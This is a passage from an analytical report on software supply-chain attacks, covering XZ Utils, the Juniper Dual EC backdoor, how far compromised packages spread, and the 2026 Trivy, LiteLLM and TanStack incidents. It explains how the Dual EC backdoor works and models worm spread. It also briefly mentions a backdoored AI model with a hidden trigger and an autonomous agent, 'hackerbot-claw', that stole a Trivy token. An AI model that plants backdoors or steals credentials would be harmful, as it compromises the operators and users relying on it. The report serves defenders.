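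Few people would have investigated a half-second delay, so it would be unwise to rely on someone doing so again. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tried a more systematic check. Language models summarised the differences between the compiled libraries of an older, clean version and 5.6.0, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the backdoor. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries but caught it when working from GPT-5's. This is a promising way to inspect an update before installing it, but the backdoor had been public for over a year by then, so the models may have learned about it in training.

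### Juniper ScreenOS

In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change gave administrator access to anyone who knew a fixed password. Another, in released versions since 2012, allowed someone to decrypt VPN traffic, the encrypted connections between a company's offices or with its remote staff. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) compared versions of the firmware and found that the essential change behind the VPN decryption was to a single constant.

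Encryption needs secret numbers that outsiders cannot guess, and ScreenOS produced them with a generator called Dual EC, at that time a US government standard. Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. One can multiply such a point by a whole number to get another point, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s, and each time it runs it computes

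output = x(sQ), and next secret = x(sP),

where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. It also drops the first 16 bits of the output.

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one complete output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover the point sQ among a manageable set of candidates. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

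and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the person can predict every number the generator will produce. Without d, the same output is useless.

Cryptographers had pointed out this danger in 2007. Juniper said that ScreenOS avoided it by using Juniper's own Q instead of the standard one and by passing the output through a second generator that would hide it. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error made the software always skip the second generator. The firewall also sends a random value unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, and they found that the version that introduced Dual EC in 2008 had lengthened this value from 20 bytes to 32. That gave an eavesdropper enough raw output to carry out the calculation. The intruder in 2012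 therefore had to change very little. It is not known whether the earlier weaknesses were accidental.

The team could not test the intruder's constant because they did not know the matching secret value, d. They put their own constant into the firmware of a real Juniper device and decrypted a VPN connection from recorded traffic. The experiment shows that anyone who held the intruder's secret could have eavesdropped this way on devices running the altered firmware, but not whether anyone did or whose traffic they read.

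The change was very hard to detect at every stage. The old and new constants both look like random digits, and no one can tell by inspecting them whether someone knows the matching secret. Customers received official firmware from Juniper, and the VPN worked normally. The eavesdropper could sit elsewhere on the network without ever contacting the firewall, so the firewall's logs would contain no trace of the attack. Only Juniper could easily have noticed that the constant was not the one it had chosen, and it took three years to do so. Its first repair restored the old constant, but outsiders could not check that one either, so they still had to rely on Juniper's word. Juniper later removed Dual EC altogether.

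### How much monitoring records reveal

In all three cases the malicious version was an official release from the real maker, so checking its origin before installation did not help customers detect the compromise. Odd behaviour during operation exposed two of the compromises, and a late review exposed Juniper's. Because all three were eventually discovered, they cannot show how many others remain hidden. A controlled experiment avoids that problem because the researchers know what the attacker did and can measure how much of it appears in the records.

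*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) describes seven attacks run in a test network of Windows and Linux machines while simulated users browsed, worked and installed updates. Four attacks used malicious packages from PyPI or npm. The other three imitated the 2023 compromise of 3CX's phone software, tampering with a build through leaked credentials, and the deployment of an AI model with a hidden trigger. The dataset, SynthChain, contains about 590,000 events from eleven types of monitoring record, such as logs of program starts and network connections.

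Fixed rules then searched the records for five kinds of step: installation, credential use, download, outbound connection and data theft. The rules recovered 39.1% of the expected steps using the best single source in each scenario, and 48.1% using every available source.

The study's main result is that two complementary sources improve reconstruction by about 1.6 times, but this figure compares different sets of scenarios. The best pairs recovered 63.6% of the steps (seven of eleven) in the three scenarios that had suitable pairs, while the single-source figure covers six scenarios. In a closer comparison, over three scenarios each, one type of network record recovered 27.3% of the steps by itself and 36.4% together with the machines' audit logs, a gain of a third. A well-chosen second source probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

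Manual inspection found traces of 37 of the 47 attack phases, including all 31 that involved getting in, staying in and communicating with the attacker. Only 6 of the 16 later phases, such as searching the machine and collecting files, were visible, because much of that activity took place in memory and left no record. Connecting the traces was harder still. The software could not firmly establish any of the eight links between successive steps, and it rated four as plausible based only on their timing. In one npm scenario, only 51 of 188,270 records belonged to the attack.

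The figure of under 40% is a lower limit for one deliberately simple method. When Tan and colleagues rechecked the raw records for 14 missing steps, they found that the rules had been too cautious in ten cases and that the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. A skilled analyst would probably recover more. But real defenders have disadvantages that the simulation leaves out. They don't know beforehand that an attack has happened or which steps to expect, and a large company's network produces far more ordinary activity than a laboratory's. Some of the Windows records the study treats as a single source combine several kinds of log, so the single-source result may be overstated.

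The dataset covers only what happens after installation, and the attacks in it generally finish within one session, so it doesn't test whether monitoring would catch a backdoor that waits two weeks, as the one in Orion did, or one that stays inactive until its owner needs it. Tan and colleagues advise defenders to choose records that share identifiers, rather than simply collect more, so that an analyst can match a network connection to the program that opened it. That would help with an attack that acts on the monitored machine, but it would not have helped Juniper's customers, because their firewalls had nothing unusual to record.

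## How one compromise reaches many systems

The reach of a compromise is the number of systems it gets to. This number can be far larger than the number the attacker goes on to use, as in the SolarWinds attack.

A compromise can spread by several routes. A shared dependency carries it to everyone whose software needs the altered component, including people who have never heard of that component. Automatic updates determine how quickly they receive it. Copied code carries a flaw or backdoor into projects that don't list the original as a dependency, so their developers may not hear when someone fixes the original. Reused credentials let an attacker who has broken into one machine log in to others, even if those machines don't run the compromised component.

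### Separate risks and a shared risk

Suppose 100 operators each run different software and each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, one is compromised per year. The chance that ten or more are compromised in the same year is about 1 in 13 million, and the chance that all 100 are is 1 in 10^200.

Now suppose that all 100 use the same component, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that someone compromises it. The average is still one operator per year, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody is hit, and in the other year all 100 are. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the failure of many systems from one shared cause.

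Each operator's own risk is 1% in both cases, so an operator thinking only of itself has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The difference matters to anyone who relies on several operators, such as a hospital that keeps a second AI provider in case the first fails. If both providers run the compromised component, the second is no use as a backup.

The illustration also assumes that the probability stays at 1% when operators share software, though it could be higher or lower. A widely used component has more people checking it, but it is also worth more effort to an attacker. Even if the extra checking cut each operator's risk tenfold, to 0.1%, a simultaneous failure would still be far more likely than with separate software.

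### How long the bad release is available

The live time of a malicious release, T, is how long people can download it before someone withdraws it. Suppose that N users update at random moments, on average r times a day, and always take the newest version. The chance that a particular user does not update during the live time is e^(−rT), so the expected number of users who receive the bad release is

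N(1 − e^(−rT)).

With one update a day, the formula gives these results:

| Live time | Share of users who receive the release |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2.7% |
| 3.1 hours | 12% |
| 1 day | 63% |
| 2.5 days | 92% |
| 2 weeks | more than 99.99% |

When the release is live only briefly, its reach is roughly N × r × T, so withdrawing it in half the time halves the number of people who get it. After several days, nearly everyone who will receive it already has, and withdrawing it does not remove installed copies.

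Two of the live times in the table come from real attacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time is known. The sample favours conspicuous attacks because it includes only those that someone noticed and wrote up. The first XZ Utils backdoor was available for nearly five weeks, and the Orion backdoor for months. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) quotes a much longer average of 209 days from Ohm and colleagues' older collection. That collection consisted largely of look-alike packages, which probably lasted longer because few people installed them and had a chance to notice.

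One update a day is fast for an ordinary project. Many projects on GitHub use Dependabot, a tool that checks for new versions of their dependencies and proposes updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of the declared checking schedules were daily, but third-party automation accepted only 8.17% of the proposed updates. Most of the others probably waited for a person. A training cluster that rebuilds its software every night is much closer to the model, and so is a machine that runs whatever version currently carries the tag "latest". Yang and colleagues list the use of this tag among the versioning habits of AI projects.

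Differences in how often users update matter most when a release stays up for a long time. Suppose that a tenth of users update ten times a day, as automated build machines might, and the rest never update. The average is still one update a day, and a release that is up for 40 minutes still reaches about 2.4% of users, but one that is up for two weeks reaches only 10%.

### Pinned versions and shared schedules

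A project can protect itself from sudden updates by pinning a dependency, which means naming one exact version instead of accepting any compatible newer one. In the model, users who pin everything have an r of zero until they choose to update. If 60% of users pin everything and don't update, a malicious release that is live for two weeks reaches 40% of users instead of nearly all of them. But someone who pins the malicious version while it is live may keep using it long after others have moved on.

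Most projects cannot pin everything this way, because they only set the versions of the dependencies they chose themselves. He and colleagues found that the median GitHub project in their npm sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. When they simulated pinning every direct dependency in 10,000 packages and 10,000 projects, the average number of dependencies, direct and transitive, that could still update automatically fell only from 432 to 428. In their statistical model, pinning made matters slightly worse for projects with more than about 498 dependencies. When two parts of a program require different exact versions of a package, npm installs both, each with its own dependencies.

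In a simulated year without manual updates, projects with pinned dependencies had more dependencies with known vulnerabilities, an average of 2.7 compared with 2.1 for other projects. He and colleagues recommend that developers of finished applications instead use a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones. In their sample, 44% of the GitHub projects had saved one with their code. A lock file stops automatic updates, but in npm a library's lock file has no effect on the programs that use the library.

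The model also assumes that users update at random times. If all N users instead update at the same minute each day, a release that is live for 40 minutes at a random time reaches nobody in about 97% of cases and everybody in the remaining 3%. The average number of users reached barely changes, but, as in the example of the 100 operators, the harm comes all at once. An attacker who knows the schedule can publish just before the update.

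A third possibility is for users to accept only releases that are at least c days old. A bad release then reaches nobody if its live time is shorter than c, and N(1 − e^(−r(T − c))) users if it is longer. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular GitHub projects had adopted such a delay in Dependabot within ten months of the option's introduction, most often seven days.

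A delay only works if somebody finds the problem before it ends. Automated scanners can check a package that nobody has installed, but a backdoor that stays inactive for two weeks, as Orion's did, may get past them and outlast a seven-day delay. The delay also holds back urgent fixes unless the user exempts them.

### What dependency networks measure

The model takes N as given, and researchers estimate it by drawing a network in which each package is a point and each dependency is an arrow. The standard study, *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), covered the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. It defines a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through other packages. The counterpart of reach is the set of packages that someone implicitly trusts by installing a given one.

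Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. Each of the five most influential packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Twenty maintainers together reached more than half of the registry. A less prominent package was enough for an attack in 2018, when someone persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over publishing rights and then added malicious code. Event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

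Schmid and colleagues still quoted the 79 and the 39 in 2026, when the data were eight years old. The study also reports that an average package reached about 230 others. By the study's own definitions, that average should equal the average number of packages trusted, about 80, so the two figures cannot both be plain averages over the same network. More importantly, the network leaves out versions and use. An arrow shows that one package may need another, but not whether it would accept a malicious new version or whether anyone runs it.

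He and colleagues weighted each package by its downloads, using a 2023 snapshot of npm with 1.57 million packages. Compromising a random one of the 1,000 most influential packages would affect an average of 1.93% of npm downloads if everyone accepted updates automatically. That is over 200 million downloads a day, though many are repeat downloads by the same machines. The concentration of influence in relatively few packages also helps defenders. In the simulation, the average impact fell by 30% when the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, assuming they recognised every malicious one.

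Most AI software is written in Python. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 Python packages on PyPI and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The study counted a dependency again each time it appeared in a package's tree, so these averages don't show that Python packages rely on more outside developers than npm packages do. The number of different packages in all the trees together is more informative, and it was only 57,767.

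*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps 13,486 packages from PyPI and npm made for building or using language models. About 72% of the dependency trees had fewer than five packages, while the largest had 5,205. The five best-connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents each. Transformers, a library for loading and running models, affected more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly, roughly a tenth of the collection. An attacker would therefore usually reach far more packages by compromising a hub than by compromising an AI package chosen at random. The map leaves out the general-purpose libraries that these packages share with other software.

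None of these studies counts operators, and the number of packages that depend on a library can be much higher or lower than the number of companies that run it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, 2026) instead catalogues how models, data, chips and infrastructure pass between organisations. Estimating how many AI operators one compromise would reach requires maps of both software dependencies and links between organisations, along with the versions each operator runs.

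### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

NotPetya, a program that made the computers it infected unusable, began spreading from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes. According to the security firm ESET, they had been adding a backdoor to M.E.Doc's updates since April. They used this access to release NotPetya. The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

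Once inside a company's network, NotPetya could spread without M.E.Doc. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, and it also collected login details from each infected machine and tried them on others. One unpatched computer could therefore give it the credentials to enter patched ones. The damage extended far beyond M.E.Doc's users, and a White House estimate put it at about $10 billion.

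The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. *Wired* later reported that M.E.Doc had been installed on a single computer in its Odessa office. Around 150 servers controlled logins across the company and copied their data to each other so that any one could replace the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies protected Maersk against separate failures, but they were all vulnerable to the same attack.

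The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small data files describing new threats. One of these files made Falcon read beyond the end of its input, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1% of the total, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

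In the model, where each user updates once a day at a random time, 78 minutes would reach about 5% of users. Machines running Falcon received data files whenever they were switched on and connected, so a far larger share got the faulty one. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the program itself, but that setting did not apply to the data files. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases, which send a file to a small group of machines first and stop if they crash. This limits the reach of an accident well because a crash is obvious, but it would be much less effective against a malicious update designed to behave normally during the trial.

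### The monoculture debate

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists wrote *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They compared it to a monoculture in farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of the same variety. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on nearly all, and because the computers were connected, each infected machine could infect others. The specialists wanted governments to encourage alternatives, especially in critical services. A trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft's market power published the report, but the argument does not depend on who published it.

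Critics replied that diversity costs money and can add flaws. An organisation with two operating systems needs staff who understand both, and has to test and repair both. An attacker also has two sets of flaws to look for. If each system has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 2%, while the chance that both are drops to 1 in 10,000.

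The value of that exchange depends on the kind of harm. An airline benefits from having two systems if it can run a reduced service on half of its computers. An AI developer that stores its weights on two different platforms may also keep its service running during an outage, but it is more exposed to theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

The cost argument against diversity is weaker when different organisations use different software. If half of all operators choose one inference server and half another, no operator has to run both. Volunteers and security researchers must still divide their attention between two projects, and the XZ Utils case shows how exposed a project with one tired maintainer can be. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage support Geer's central point about simultaneous failure, and the outage also shows that a security product can be the shared cause.

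### Code copied between AI servers

Choosing a different product helps only if it doesn't share the same flaw. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes one unsafe practice in inference servers from several makers. The servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked the messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it is unpacked. Someone who could send such a message to an affected server might therefore be able to run commands on it.

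Oligo Security first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max server. The developers had reused each other's code, sometimes whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had reused code from both. An operator who ran vLLM and kept SGLang as a backup would have had the same weakness in both.

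This flaw was accidental, and Oligo Security demonstrated it without describing any attack that used it. Its seriousness is open to dispute, since The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo, which sells protection against such problems, also found thousands of connections of the relevant type open to the internet. Many kinds of program use the same messaging library, so that number is not a count of vulnerable AI servers.

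Copying would spread a planted backdoor in the same way, although more slowly than an automatic update, because a developer has to choose to copy the file. The backdoor would also be harder to remove, because each copy has to be fixed separately, whereas one corrected release of a shared dependency can reach every user who accepts updates. Meta fixed its copy of the flaw in October 2024, but vLLM and Nvidia did not fix theirs until May 2025, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

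## Stolen publishing rights and self-spreading packages

Developers' laptops and build pipelines hold credentials for many other systems, including some for publishing packages. If code in a malicious package runs on one of these machines, the attacker can steal a publishing credential and use it to release a malicious version of another package. Some of the people who install that package are also developers, so the second release may yield the credentials for a third. Every release appears under the name of a genuine project, and the attacker needs some other means of access only for the first.

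Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that worked this way for much of 2026. It focused on programmers' tools, which suited the method because people who install them often publish software themselves.

No earlier attack on an AI package is reported to have spread beyond one project. In the torchtriton attack on PyTorch in December 2022, the attackers exploited the installer's rules and needed no stolen credential. In December 2024 someone published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. According to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*, these versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's machine. The company removed both and released a clean version, but within days users reported two more malicious ones. PyPI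 reviewed the attack and traced the second pair to a publishing token that nobody had revoked. Unrevoked credentials also enabled two of the 2026 attacks.

### How Shai-Hulud spread

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages, copying itself from one victim to the next without anyone directing it. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found one that could publish to npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and released new versions of them. Installing one of those versions could start the process again.

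Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 180 npm packages. The worm also copied stolen secrets into public GitHub repositories and made victims' private repositories public. This made the attack easy to notice, but it also meant other criminals could collect the same secrets.

Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new packages each infected one leads to before someone withdraws it. Call this number R. Suppose that v machines install the infected package each hour, that it stays up for T hours, that a fraction p of those machines hold a usable publishing credential, and that each credential covers q packages that are still clean. Then

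R = v × T × p × q.

Suppose 50 machines an hour install the package for three hours, 2% of them hold a credential, and each credential covers two clean packages. R is then 6. The outbreak grows while R is above 1, so in this example people would have to withdraw each release within half an hour to stop it. Projects can also reduce p by requiring a person to approve every release on a separate device, because a stolen token is then not enough. R also falls on its own as the worm runs out of clean packages. But v and q differ enormously between packages, and one infected maintainer with many popular packages could revive an outbreak that was dying out.

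Krebs on Security attributes the Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP. But Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido quoted by Help Net Security, says that TeamPCP cloned the worm later, that nothing indicates it was behind the original, and that the original author is still unknown. The clone is called Mini Shai-Hulud, which may explain some of the confusion. In May 2026 the source code of a third version appeared online, so others can now use the method.

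### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines, where it can often read the same secrets as the rest of the pipeline. This made it a good place for TeamPCP to begin collecting credentials.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows and stole a token with broad permissions. Aqua responded by issuing new credentials and cancelling the old ones, but not all at the same moment. It later acknowledged that an intruder might have used an old credential that still worked to read the new ones. About three weeks after the original theft, TeamPCP used the access that remained.

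On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, TeamPCP began by moving 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, to point to malicious code. (BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76.) A tag is a label that points to a particular version of some code, and its owner can move it, so pipelines that used the moved tags received the malicious code even though nobody had edited the pipelines. A malicious release of Trivy itself followed four minutes later. Aqua revoked the stolen token that evening, but on 22 March the attackers pushed two more malicious versions directly to Docker Hub, a public store of container images, where they stayed for about ten hours.

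The gateway LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that allowed the compromised scanner to lead to a compromised release. The project had not pinned Trivy to one version. All the steps of its build pipeline shared one environment, so the scan could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the image registries. Correcting any one of these weaknesses would probably have prevented the attackers from getting LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the scanner.

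On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. Both contained code that collected cloud keys, login keys, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to an outside server. In the first version, the code ran only when someone used LiteLLM's gateway. The second added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program on the machine ever used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the two releases were live for about 40 minutes and that the attackers seem to have uploaded them straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's official release process. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the GitHub repository had no matching release.

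The malicious LiteLLM release was live only briefly, probably in part because the attackers made a mistake. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch noticed that his machine had run out of memory soon after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malicious code started a new Python process, which read the same start-up file and started another, and so on until memory ran out. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published what he had found.

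People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the project built it from pinned dependencies. Several frameworks for building AI agents install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, so developers who had never chosen it could still have received the malicious release if they used one of these frameworks without pinning LiteLLM's version.

On 27 March, eight days after the Trivy attack, TeamPCP published altered versions of the Python package from Telnyx, a company that provides phone and messaging services to other programs. The malicious versions stayed on PyPI for about six hours.

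### Counting the victims of March

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that the campaign may have exposed, and gave a figure of about 434,000 pipelines. In a statement quoted by CPO Magazine, CloudSEK warned that these numbers "describe reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every listed organisation or stole every credential. The 434,000 may not be pipelines, because The Hacker News (2026) and SOCRadar both describe them as files that the attackers captured. One pipeline can produce many files, so the figure is a poor guide to how many separate pipelines the attackers reached.

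Most of the exposure seems to have come from Trivy, although news reports usually attribute these figures to LiteLLM. Of the 2,188 dated organisation records that SOCRadar examined, 2,085 (95%) showed activity before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after TeamPCP moved Trivy's tags. At most 103 organisations in this collection could have been exposed first through LiteLLM. LiteLLM may have had more victims than that, because the files came mainly from build pipelines and would not cover many developers' laptops.

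SOCRadar's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day works out at about 94,000 in the 40 minutes on PyPI, and many of those would have been for older versions. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands of automated installations SOCRadar suggests.

The type of credentials stolen matters more for the cycle than the number of organisations affected. In the records, 55 organisations had exposed Docker tokens and 184 had exposed an older type of GitHub token. Some of these tokens could have let the attackers publish more software. Another 157 had exposed keys for OpenAI's models, which attackers could use at the organisations' expense but which do not by themselves give access to OpenAI's systems.

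Australian police, who arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August, estimate that the group's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials. The police and CloudSEK counted different things, so the smaller number of organisations doesn't contradict the firm's list. The allegations against the two men had not been tested in court when the police announced them.

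### TanStack and OpenAI

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries that many websites and applications use. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. They published them through TanStack's own build pipeline, so the releases had valid provenance attestations.

The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud wave, which affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM (2026). One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package for using models from Mistral, the French AI developer. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and had never installed that package, so this time the malicious code did not reach it. A connection between two products on a network diagram therefore does not necessarily mean that they share a dependency.

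OpenAI installed a malicious TanStack package. The company reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attack affected two employees' devices. The attackers got into a limited number of internal source-code repositories that those employees could access and stole a small amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that they reached customer data or production systems, took other code or altered any product. An outside forensics firm helped OpenAI, but the conclusion is the company's own.

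The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. An attacker could have used them to make a fake application look like OpenAI's, which would have started another round of the cycle with far more users. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so. It replaced the certificates, worked with platform providers to block new approvals under the old ones, and told macOS users to update their applications by 12 June.

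OpenAI had already begun setting its package managers to refuse very new releases, a defence discussed in the previous section. It had sped up this work after an earlier attack on Axios, another JavaScript library. But the two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download that exposed the certificates.

### LiteLLM again

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, separating the build steps, pinning more of its tools and starting to sign its container images. On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release.

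LiteLLM's first explanations were partly wrong. On 22 October, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the project suspected an intruder had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and found GitHub tokens in a log. LiteLLM replaced this explanation the next day with a fuller account, which The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes in detail.

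On 27 May, someone at the project had accidentally put a configuration file into a public repository. It contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, which the company used to run AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. The attacker took the token and that evening used LiteLLM's own build system to obtain the tokens of two engineers who could approve releases. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of those build runs.

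The published timeline lists nothing further until 21 October. That morning the attacker switched off some of the repository's protections and changed the release pipeline to take its source from "Berri-AI", a copy whose name differed from the real "BerriAI" by one hyphen. The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at 11:39 UTC.

Until that week, a release also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed the rule to speed up a series of bug fixes, so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker may have been watching the repository and waiting for this change, but the timing could equally have been a coincidence.

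Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack 27 minutes after the release. PyPI withdrew the release 77 minutes later. This time the attack also exposed container users, because malicious container images were available until 14:20 UTC, two hours and 34 minutes in all. The images carried tags such as "latest" and "main-stable", so a machine that always fetched the current image would have received a malicious one automatically.

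The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz that the malicious release was downloaded about 49,000 times from PyPI. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, according to Socket, another security firm. At that average rate, it would have had about 237,000 downloads in the 104 minutes that the release was up. The malicious version had roughly a fifth of that number, probably because many machines were pinned to an older version. These figures don't measure how many machines downloaded the package.

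The malicious code looked for the login files of coding assistants such as Claude and Codex, and tried to copy the model providers' credentials from LiteLLM's database. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

Attacks on AI developers' tools continued later in October with Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, and in November with Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents.

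### Quiet preparation and noisy release

The table separates the time an attacker spent preparing from the time the malicious release was available. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Attack | Entry route | Preparation | Live time | Discoverer | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | Access left over after an incomplete credential rotation | Up to three weeks | About 10 hours for the later Docker images | – | Stolen credentials, and a breach of a European Commission cloud account |
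| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials exposed to the malicious Trivy | Under five days | About 40 minutes | Callum McMahon, FutureSearch | Stolen credentials, and an incident at Mercor |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The project's own build pipeline | – | – (84 versions published in six minutes) | Outside security researchers | Credentials stolen from OpenAI repositories |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked master key that nobody had revoked | 11 days after first access | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes for container images | Lidor Machluf, Upwind | Attempts to use stolen cloud credentials |

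In the October attack, the attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days without the project noticing. Only a few people could see the intrusion, and the attacker deleted some of the evidence. Once the release was public, thousands of machines ran it. Security firms that scan new packages could also examine it, and an outsider discovered the attack in less than half an hour.

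The attackers' aims also made the releases easier to detect. Code that collects every secret on a machine and sends them all away at once is relatively easy to recognise, but it can succeed within minutes, and a thief who already has the credentials has little reason to keep the release hidden. An attacker who wanted lasting access might have used the same 11 days to make one small change to LiteLLM's source, as the XZ Utils attacker tried to do. The short live times in the table show how quickly people find mass credential theft, but they are weak evidence of how quickly people would find a more restrained attacker with the same access.

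A stolen credential keeps working after the malicious release is removed, until its owner cancels it, and the owner may not know about the theft. Months later, SOCRadar found someone offering data from the March campaign for sale on the messaging service Telegram. For these attacks, the time until the last stolen credential stops working often matters more than how long the release was available.

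### Confirmed breaches at AI companies and their suppliers

CloudSEK's list names Nvidia, Cisco and many other large companies, but being listed does not confirm that a company was breached. SOCRadar treats a match as evidence of whose system a captured file came from, and rates only 56% of the records as high confidence. Volkswagen's entry shows 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

Far fewer breaches have firm confirmation. The clearest one at a leading AI developer is OpenAI's, and the company said the attackers got a limited set of credentials and changed no products. Outside the AI industry, the European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that the malicious version of Trivy had led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. Stolen pipeline credentials can therefore lead to a serious breach, though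 most of the exposed organisations have reported nothing similar.

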